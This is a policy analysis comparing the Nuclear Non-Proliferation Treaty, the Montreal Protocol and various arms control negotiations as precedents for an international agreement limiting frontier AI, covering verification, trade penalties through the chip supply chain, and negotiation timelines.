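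According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The article gives two reasons why the treaty might have this effect. Inspections let governments see what their rivals are doing, which makes cheating riskier, and domestic politics help keep a government in compliance.

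Because states choose whether to join the treaty, comparing members with non-members can make it look very successful even if it did nothing. Suppose that there are 100 states. Eighty have no interest in the bomb, and all of them join. The other 20 are tempted, and half of them join. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect, and that half of the tempted states start a weapons programme whether they are members or not. Five of the 90 members (about 6 percent) will then have a programme, compared with five of the ten non-members (50 percent).

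Researchers have tried to correct for this with data on military rivalries, nuclear industries and other influences, but they can't observe how much a government privately wanted the bomb. There are also few non-members left to compare with. Another CSIS article, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, cites Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's summary of 13 statistical studies and notes that the results vary. In their own 2016 study, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for why states joined and concluded that the treaty had reduced proliferation.

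Factors other than the treaty also discouraged the spread of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service mentions alliances and security guarantees, sometimes called a "nuclear umbrella", as ways to persuade states that they don't need their own bomb. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programmes. The NPT probably made that pressure easier to apply, because Washington could demand that they keep a promise rather than simply obey. The treaty seems to have helped, though nobody can measure its effect well.

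The treaty did not restrain the countries that most wanted the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, and by 1992 the IAEA suspected that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea threatened to leave in 1993, froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, withdrew in 2003 after that deal collapsed, and tested a bomb in 2006. No other state has withdrawn. The United Nations does not accept the withdrawal as legitimate, and the usual figure of 191 members still includes North Korea, but this has not made the country give up any warheads.

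Having nine nuclear powers instead of twenty is a good result, because they have so far deterred one another from using their weapons. A treaty on superintelligence that left as many exceptions would be a poor result if supporters of a ban are right about the danger, because a single exception could be fatal to everyone.

### The nuclear powers' side of the bargain

NPT members hold a conference about every five years to review the treaty. The latest, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that an important cause was a paragraph saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected this and complained that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear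 facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) puts part of the blame on the five recognised nuclear powers. Flatoff and Kimball support this, reporting that the five criticised one another in public but worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that later versions dropped or weakened passages on the expansion of arsenals and on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. A reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control was also dropped.

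The treaty still legally binds every member, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, three months before the conference ended, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in more than half a century. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010 and extended it in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the main numerical limits for one more year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never answered. The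 week after the treaty expired, Fox News reported that Russia would still observe the limits if the United States did.

The American explanation is that China is now a third power to consider. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, told delegates in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear rival no longer made sense, RFE/RL reported. China has long said that the United States and Russia should make large cuts before it accepts any limit. It has more than 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

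The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint statement, published by Xinhua as the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The last promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but sets no limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first, which may be a small sign of flexibility. But that same morning, Trump said that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. Even after such a cut, the United States would have about five times as many as China.

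The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there was no basis for claims that formal talks would start soon, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In Cole (2026), *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, an International Crisis Group analyst says China succeeded by avoiding a commitment to a negotiation it considers unfair.

### A limit that starts with the leaders

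The NPT required the least of the countries that were furthest ahead. A limit on frontier AI would have to start with the leading countries, since American and Chinese companies build the most capable systems. Copying the NPT's structure would not help, because exempting every country that had frontier models before a certain date would let the United States and China keep racing. A halt to AI development looks more like the Baruch Plan, which also would have required the leading country to stop.

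Supporters of a halt can reasonably reply that no country has a superintelligence yet, so in this respect the United States and China are in the position of the non-nuclear states of 1968. Some of those states could have built the bomb. Sweden had done years of research towards one and West Germany had the industry for it, but Sweden ratified the NPT in 1970 and West Germany in 1975. A ban on superintelligence would also apply to every country on the same terms, so it would avoid the criticism that the NPT disarmed only countries that had no nuclear weapons.

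But West Germany gave up the option of a bomb while protected by an ally that had thousands. Nobody can offer the United States or China that kind of guarantee. Each would have to verify for itself that the other had stopped. The governments of 1968 had also seen photographs of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a future technology may not cause any comparable horror before governments have to decide whether to control it.

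Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which makes restraint harder for the leading country. Once a country is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, extra warheads add little, so it loses little by accepting a ceiling. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. If there is none, a leading country that agrees to stop always gives up something valuable. But in 2021 they judged that the great powers knew more about each other than the Americans and Soviets did in 1946, and had less directly opposed interests.

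In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, proposes an agreement that keeps more of the NPT's structure. Ferguson compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and uses the example of Mythos, the bug-finding model that Anthropic withheld in April 2026. Ferguson fears that China, expecting an American cyberattack it could not withstand, might move first and take control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Ferguson wants the United States and China to negotiate arms control that covers AI, and to use their joint dominance of the technology to keep models like Mythos from spreading to others. AI companies would also have to agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

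Washington and Beijing would accept such a regime more readily than a halt, because both would keep what they have. It could also make dangerous models harder for criminals and smaller states to get. On its own, though, it would not stop either government or its companies from building something far more capable in private. It would also have had to come quickly. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, a period that began in October if counted from April 2026.

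The Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its strategic forces until it had caught up, so agreements of that kind had to wait until the 1970s. Ferguson addresses this awkward part of the nuclear history by arguing that China should do the opposite and negotiate now, because a country that is behind is exposed to attack.

China may well have an interest in an AI agreement, but countries that are behind have seldom acted on such an interest. The Soviet Union was far more vulnerable in 1946 than China is now, and it chose to build a bomb. China is behind in nuclear weapons today and has resisted talks about limits. American companies are also giving China reason to suspect that an AI agreement would lock in the American lead, as the Soviet Union suspected the Baruch Plan would. Ferguson quotes a May 2026 statement in which Anthropic urges the United States "to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

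The gap between the two leading countries is more favourable to an agreement in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did, and needed more than twenty years to match American strategic forces. If a lagging country wants to be nearly level before it negotiates, China is much closer to that point in AI than the Soviet Union was for most of the early Cold War.

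## The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

Unlike the NPT, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 placed its first and heaviest duties on the leading countries. Rich countries made and used most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they agreed to cut them first. Governments have since phased out 99.5 percent of these chemicals worldwide, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. A limit on frontier AI would also have to start with the leaders, so the protocol is a more encouraging precedent than the NPT in this respect. But the chemicals were much easier to give up than frontier AI would be, and much of the treaty's success depended on that.

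### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and aerosol sprays since the 1930s. CFCs are very stable and don't burn, which made them convenient. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that this stability was dangerous. CFCs would last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, and more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, causing skin cancer and damaging crops.

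In 1975, before anyone had measured ozone loss from CFCs, the World Meteorological Organization issued its first global statement on the risk (WMO, 2025). Around the end of the 1970s, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays. These bans cost little because other propellants worked well enough.

On 22 March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework treaty that didn't limit any chemical. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their research station was thinning dramatically every spring. Satellites showed that the thinning covered all of Antarctica. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), the year's lowest ozone reading fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985. Scientists count anything below 220 as part of the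 hole.

Talks on a protocol opened in December 1986, and governments adopted it on 16 September 1987. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, once at least eleven states with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. It took effect fourteen and a half years after Molina and Rowland's paper, but governments adopted it only 28 months after the report of the ozone hole.

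When delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. Supporters of an AI treaty can fairly cite this as a case of governments acting before they had proof. But those governments had a measurement of ozone loss that nobody seriously disputed and a map of it that anyone could understand, and there is no such measurement of the risk from superintelligence.

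### Modest cuts that grew

The first targets were a compromise. American negotiators had wanted eventual cuts of up to 95 percent, and the European Community had wanted little more than a freeze. They settled on halving CFC consumption by 1998. Within five years the parties had replaced this with a complete phase-out by 1996:

| | Agreed in 1987 | Agreed in London, 1990 | Agreed in Copenhagen, 1992 | Final date for developing countries |
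|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | Cut by 50% from 1998 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 | 2010 |
| Halons (used in fire extinguishers) | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000 | End by 1994 | 2010 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | End by 2000 | End by 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | End by 2005 | End by 1996 | 2015 |

Governments could move this fast because a procedure called adjustment lets the parties tighten the limit on any chemical the treaty already covers without a new ratification. The parties first try to reach consensus. Under the 1987 text, if they failed, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided it accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. This kept many small consumers from overruling the large ones. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN formally notifies them.

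In practice, adjustments to the Montreal Protocol have taken effect well under a year after the parties agreed on them. They agreed on the first set on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). A later set took less than nine months, according to a UN notice, *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997).

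Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016, governments agreed in Kigali to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs don't harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment only in 2022.

An AI treaty could copy the adjustment procedure almost word for word, with a compute threshold in place of a consumption limit. The Montreal parties mostly tightened their limits, and companies with replacements to sell had reason to welcome that. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* instead expects a compute threshold to start low and rise as conditions for safe development are met, and warns that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy those conditions whatever their purpose.

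Starting with modest limits, as the Montreal Protocol did, would be riskier for AI. Ozone damage depends on how much of the chemicals has built up in the atmosphere, so a weak first limit allows more damage, but later cuts still help. If the danger comes from a single uncontrollable AI system, a first limit too weak to prevent that system fails completely, and there may be no chance to strengthen it.

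The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), the official 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere, if governments keep their current policies. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

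The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather, and reports that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. The protocol's exemption for chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products is a more serious problem, because some of these chemicals escape into the air. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

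### Why it paid to join

A country that gives up a useful chemical bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, since the ozone layer protects everyone. Production may also move to countries without limits, which economists call leakage. Each country would therefore do best if the others gave up the chemical and it did not.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, thinks the Montreal Protocol worked because it changed this calculation. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require substantial cuts, all at the same time. Any two of these are easy to achieve without the third. For example, almost every country will join and obey a treaty that requires nothing.

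The protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them, an approach the OECD describes as novel. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside it. Later restrictions covered exports of the chemicals to those countries and imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers.

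The protocol let developing countries with low consumption delay their cuts by ten years, but China and India still held back because replacements would be expensive. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching. Its first three-year budget was \$160 million, with another \$80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

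A simple model shows how the penalty and the payments work together. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country $c$, and the fund pays $m$ of that. Exclusion from the whole world market would cost it $t$, and a share $s$ of that market is already inside the treaty. Ignoring any benefit to its own people from a thicker ozone layer, the country gains by joining if

$$s \ge \frac{c-m}{t}$$

If $c$ is \$10 million, $t$ is \$30 million and there is no fund, the country should join once a third of the market is in the treaty. If the fund pays \$6 million, about 13 percent is enough. Each new member raises $s$ and gives the remaining countries more reason to join. The treaty could not enter into force until its members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so $s$ was already high when it took effect.

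In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett adds that the threat of trade restrictions was so credible that the parties never had to carry it out. Barrett also credits the treaty's permanent obligations and its limits on both production and consumption, which prevented leakage.

Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases. Kyoto required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by only about 5 percent on average, and only for 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified it, partly for fear of leakage. China and India took part, but the treaty did not require them to cut their emissions. Russia's limit was equal to its 1990 emissions, but by 2005 it was emitting 29 percent less than that and had surplus allowances to sell. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in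 2005 they were 25 percent above it, and the government had given up on the target.

Attempts to fix one of these problems made another worse. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan would ratify it only if they could count more of the carbon that their forests absorb, so keeping them in meant accepting smaller cuts. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has more than 190 parties, but it doesn't legally bind them to meet the goals they set, as the Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out.

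The history of HFCs partly tests Barrett's account, since two treaties have covered them. Kyoto did little to limit them. In 2009 Barrett proposed moving them to the Montreal Protocol or to a new agreement modelled on it, and in 2016 governments moved them to the Montreal Protocol. The Multilateral Fund has since approved at least 91 national plans for cutting HFCs, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). But scientists measure more of one HFC in the air than countries' reports can account for. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties encouraged countries to voluntarily share data on the discrepancy.

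Money is also becoming a problem. The fund had a record \$965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between \$1.23 billion and \$1.69 billion for the next three years. Governments agreed on \$695 million, nearly half of which is unspent money from earlier years.

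Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States accepted the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because of what it expected to gain and lose from each. American officials in the 1980s thought that cutting CFCs would benefit their country far more than it cost, even if no other country followed. Few American politicians believed the same about cutting greenhouse gases. In a reply published with the article, Daniel Magraw objects that ozone depletion and climate change differ in other ways and that governments don't decide on treaties by costs and benefits alone.

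Sunstein and Barrett can both be right, because Sunstein explains why a leading country wanted a treaty and Barrett explains why others joined it. For AI, this means trade penalties and payments could help spread an agreement but probably could not start one. The United States and China would first have to believe that a limit was worth what they would give up.

### What could replace frontier AI

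A new treaty can reuse the Montreal Protocol's clauses, but the technology it covers may lack the properties that made CFCs easier to restrict. CFCs had replacements and little military value. Armed forces relied on halons, which the protocol also restricted, to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but no government expected halons to give it a decisive advantage in war.

A small number of large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The biggest, DuPont, made about a quarter of them, but CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. The American aerosol ban had already cost American producers part of their market while their European competitors went on selling. If more American limits were coming, American producers had good reason to want foreign companies under the same rules. In 1986 the American industry's main lobby group endorsed international limits. In March 1988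 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont could expect to sell replacements for CFCs at higher prices, in a market that the treaty guaranteed. Many of these replacements were not ready in 1987. Companies had done little work on them while CFCs remained legal and cheap, and the treaty gave them a reason to finish it. Governments can therefore agree on a limit before every replacement is available.

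A phase-out can work only if replacements are possible, as halons show. Rich countries stopped making new halons in 1994, but aircraft still carry recycled ones because the industry has been slow to find anything that works as well. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), delegates were still discussing the use of one halon in civil aviation.

The replacement for a CFC keeps a refrigerator cold without destroying ozone. A replacement for frontier AI models would have to do the work people want from them without the danger. That is hard because customers buy a new frontier model for its greater capability, which, as Scher pointed out, also makes it more dangerous. A replacement can also cause a new problem, as HFCs did by warming the climate.

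The closest equivalent would be a highly capable system that its developers could prove was safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a research programme with this aim, in which researchers would extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned and prove mathematically that these meet safety requirements. A company that succeeded could sell its system while a treaty banned its competitors' systems, and it would have much the same reason to support the treaty as DuPont had. No company is in that position today, so most frontier developers would only lose from a strict limit.

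Those losses would be large. CFCs were a sideline for DuPont, but some leading AI companies have no other significant business. Chip designers, data-centre owners and their investors would lose too. A treaty that limited only the training of new models would reduce the losses, because companies could go on selling the models they already had and would still need chips to run them. Investors would still lose, however, because share prices reflect what they expect from future models.

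The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund works because rich countries pay poorer ones and the sums are small for the countries that pay. A similar fund could not compensate the biggest losers from an AI treaty, which would be American companies, probably followed by Chinese ones, because no richer group of countries exists to pay them. Each government would have to compensate its own companies or overrule their objections.

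A fund might still help bring in other countries. Few of them train frontier models, so they would give up little income now. But the Harvard International Review notes the fear that limits could keep poorer countries from ever catching up. The fund could offer computing time or free use of permitted models, which those governments may want more than cash.

### Trade measures through the chip supply chain

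The protocol's trade measures are easier to adapt, because advanced AI depends on goods that few countries can make. The most advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips, chipmaking machines or spare parts to any country outside it. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all joined, $s$ would be close to 1 for the most advanced chips. A country that wanted to build large data centres with imported chips would have a strong reason to join.

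These measures would put much less pressure on China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so China already bears much of the penalty a treaty would threaten, and it is developing its own chips in response. Members could instead offer to lift the restrictions if China joined, but they would then be supplying the equipment the treaty was meant to limit. They would probably want inspectors in the data centres that received the chips.

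Other countries also could not easily use trade to bring the United States into a treaty. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on American military protection. Barrett warned in 2008 that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility, and a Taiwanese threat to stop supplying American companies would be a clear example.

Even where the threat is credible, a chip embargo would work more slowly than a CFC embargo. A factory that used CFCs constantly needed new supplies, but a data centre can run for years on the chips it has, so a country that expected to be shut out could stockpile chips first. Smuggling could also weaken the embargo. In November 2026, the Montreal parties failed to agree on further measures against illegal trade in the chemicals the protocol controls, and AI chips are worth far more per kilogram.

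People can also use AI over the internet without importing any chips. The protocol faced a similar difficulty with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. The 1987 text required the parties to consider banning imports of these goods from countries outside the treaty, and in 1993 they decided a ban was not feasible. Software written with the help of a banned AI model would be just as hard to recognise. Members of an AI treaty could still block a foreign company that openly sold access to such a model.

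A chip embargo would therefore be most useful after the United States and China had agreed on a limit. The two countries and their suppliers could then keep companies from moving training runs to a third country.

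## How long agreements have taken and what made some of them fast

The NPT took more than eight years to get from the Irish resolution of 1961 to entry into force, while the Montreal Protocol entered into force about two years after talks opened. Governments adopted one convention five months after the Chernobyl accident, which had prompted it. Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called in 1954 for the nuclear powers to stop all nuclear tests, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force.

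The table below follows thirteen efforts, counting in years from the first serious proposal for each. Most of the signature and entry-into-force dates for the global arms treaties come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2022). The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. For example, the Outer Space Treaty looks slow if counted from President Eisenhower's proposal to the United Nations in 1960, and very fast if counted from the American and Soviet drafts of June 1966.

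| Agreement | First serious proposal | Talks open | Signature | Entry into force | Inspections begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Dec 1920 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.7 | None |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Apr 1954 | 4.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 | None |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Apr 1954 | 4.6 | 42.5 | Not after 72 years | Monitoring only |
| Outer Space Treaty | Sept 1960 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 | None in orbit |
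| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Dec 1961 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 8.3 | About 10 |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | June 1968 | 5.3 | 22.4 | 24.4 | 24.1 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Aug 1968 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 6.6 | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | About 12 | About 24 | About 29 | About 29 |
| START I | May 1982 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | May 1986 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | None |
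| Landmine ban | Oct 1996 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 | None in practice |
| New START | Apr 2009 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Autonomous weapons rules | Nov 2013 | 0.5 | No agreed text after 13 years | | |

The list deliberately includes extremes, so its average would mean little. But it does show that formal talks often take up a small part of the total time. They lasted about three months for the Washington treaty and less than three weeks for the landmine ban, whose text delegates adopted in Oslo in September 1997. Waiting for talks to start, or for ratification afterwards, can take longer. Some talks are slow too. START I, the first treaty to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, took nine years to negotiate, as MIRI notes. The Soviet Union then dissolved, and four of its successor states had to join the treaty before inspectors could begin work in 1995.

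### Three slow cases

The Chemical Weapons Convention took so long largely because of its inspections. Almost every industrial country has factories that handle chemicals with military uses, so negotiators had to list the chemicals, decide what companies would declare, and protect trade secrets. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections until 1987. After signature, the convention needed 65 ratifications to enter into force. In the meantime, a preparatory commission hired and trained inspectors, who started work within weeks of entry into force. The convention now covers nearly every country, and the United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile by 2023.

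Supporters of the comprehensive test ban got around a veto on adopting the treaty but left one on its taking effect. In 1996, India blocked consensus on the text in the Conference on Disarmament. Supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote (Global Issues, *Arms Trade Treaty May Take Years to Be Legally Binding*, 2013). But the treaty could not take effect until 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, ratified it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

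Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have the same problem at an earlier stage. They take place under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where states decide by consensus. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) observes that the states most actively developing such weapons are also the ones blocking agreement. Governments took up the subject in November 2013. Ten years later they asked an expert group to formulate elements of an agreement before a review conference in 2026, without deciding what legal form the agreement would take. In November 2026 they gave experts two more years to draw up the text, and still left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

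### What larger samples show

*International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a dataset of 170 agreements on a range of subjects, recording how long each negotiation lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) analysed 168 agreements. In these data, agreements made since 1945 took an average of about 2.9 years from the first written proposal to signature. Security agreements proposed by a great power took only slightly longer, about 3.2 years.

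Simonelli also found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, security negotiations took longer and negotiations on other subjects were shorter. One possible reason is that organisations take up the security problems that the major powers have failed to settle among themselves. If so, having someone else make the first proposal would not make those problems easier to settle.

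The United States signed six strategic nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia between 1972 and 2010. Formal talks took about three and a half years on average, but ranged from about six months to nine years. Two of the quickly negotiated treaties achieved less than their signing suggested. START II of 1993 never entered into force, and the Congressional Research Service describes the 2002 treaty that replaced it as less detailed.

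Trade agreements provide better statistics because there are so many of them. In Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, two economists study 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news archives for the day governments announced talks and the day they reached a deal, and found an average gap of 28 months. They then estimated how various conditions change the rate at which unfinished talks conclude. With other conditions held equal, that rate depends on the number of parties $n$ roughly as

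$$\text{rate of conclusion} \propto n^{-0.64}$$

Talks among ten parties conclude at about 36 percent of the rate of talks between two. Ye compiled a separate dataset of trade bargaining and also found that talks between two parties end sooner. Talks between countries in different regions conclude at about half the rate of talks within one region.

Moser and Rose also list the global trade rounds. The 1947 round had 23 participants and took six months, while the round that ended in 1994 had 123 participants and took 91 months. The number of participants can't fully explain the difference, because a round in the early 1960s took 22 months with 26 participants, only three more than in 1947. Later rounds also dealt with harder subjects.

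Selection bias also affects averages such as 28 months or 2.9 years, because they count only talks that ended in a deal. Nearly half of the preferential trade negotiations that the United States and Canada began between 1980 and 2020 produced no agreement.

Governments can also choose terms that make a deal easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) uses a random sample of agreements across subjects and finds that bargaining took twice as long when the agreement had no fixed end date. The explanation is that a state has more reason to hold out for good terms if it will have to live with them indefinitely. States may also tend to put end dates on simpler matters, which would explain part of the difference. The drawback of an end date is that the parties have to negotiate again or let the agreement lapse, as happened with New START.

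*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) covers ratification from 1976 to 2020. States joined more slowly when a treaty imposed strong obligations and when they had rivalries with other states. They joined faster when a treaty's terms were precise and it delegated tasks such as monitoring to another body.

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) compared the share of signatories that had not ratified across a database of 128 arms control agreements. Neither intrusive verification nor dispute procedures had a significant relationship with that share, and agreements with more verification had slightly fewer missing ratifications. This result is compatible with the previous one, since one study measures how quickly states ratify and the other measures how many signatories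 fail to ratify. Both give some reason to doubt that inspections discourage legislatures from ratifying. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect domestic politics instead, but their data cannot test that.

### The test ban of July 1963

American, British and Soviet delegations met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 25 July. The three countries had been negotiating on and off since October 1958, and most of the technical work and much of the arguing took place before the eleven days in Moscow.

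Inspections had been the main obstacle. Monitoring stations could detect explosions in the air, but seismologists could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes, so the United States wanted teams to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. The two sides had also not agreed on what inspectors could do.

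In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties, one banning all nuclear tests and one that left out underground tests. The second did not require inspectors in any country. The Soviet Union rejected it. Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and on 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a ban limited to tests in the air, in space and underwater.

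Sokov (2025), a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, uses this case in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations* to argue that delegations should keep meeting even when they see no prospect of progress. He thinks a serious crisis can create an unusually good moment for agreement because both sides want to steady the relationship. The old test ban talks gave Kennedy and Khrushchev something they could finish quickly. This is plausible, but the crisis alone can't explain the result, since it did not produce the comprehensive ban that both governments said they also wanted.

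In Moscow, the Western side gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions in exchange for a right to withdraw. The Soviet side stopped insisting that the deal include a non-aggression pact. The United States did not recognise East Germany, so the negotiators also had to settle how countries could join. Each of the three governments became an official custodian of the treaty, so that a country could sign in the capital of a government that recognised it.

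The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty needed ratification only by its three original parties to enter into force. It was signed on 5 August, the US Senate approved it within two months, and it took effect on 10 October.

Fallout from testing fell sharply, a large public benefit. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, and each conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign and continued testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The original talks had been about a ban on all tests, but a treaty banning them was not signed until 33 years after this one.

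### Five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. In early May the leaders of seven large industrial democracies called for a convention requiring countries to report such accidents.

Government experts met at the IAEA in Vienna on 21 July. By 15 August they had finished two drafts, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September. The members already had an institution to host the talks, and it had published voluntary guidelines in 1985 on what countries should report after a release of radiation across borders. Much of the work was turning those guidelines into binding duties.

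The notification convention also needed only three states to agree to be bound, and it could enter into force thirty days after they did. A state could consent by signature alone if its own law allowed. Other states could declare that they would apply the convention provisionally while their legislatures considered it. It took effect on 27 October, six months and a day after the explosion.

States accepted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident quickly, partly because it required little of them. A country must report an accident that could harm its neighbours, but the convention does not set safety standards for reactors or provide for inspections. Governments left those harder matters for later. The Convention on Nuclear Safety opened for signature in 1994 and took effect in 1996. It relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties.

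### Five navies in Washington

The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the main weapons of the great powers, took even less time. The conference opened on 12 November 1921, and the treaty was ready for signature on 6 February 1922.

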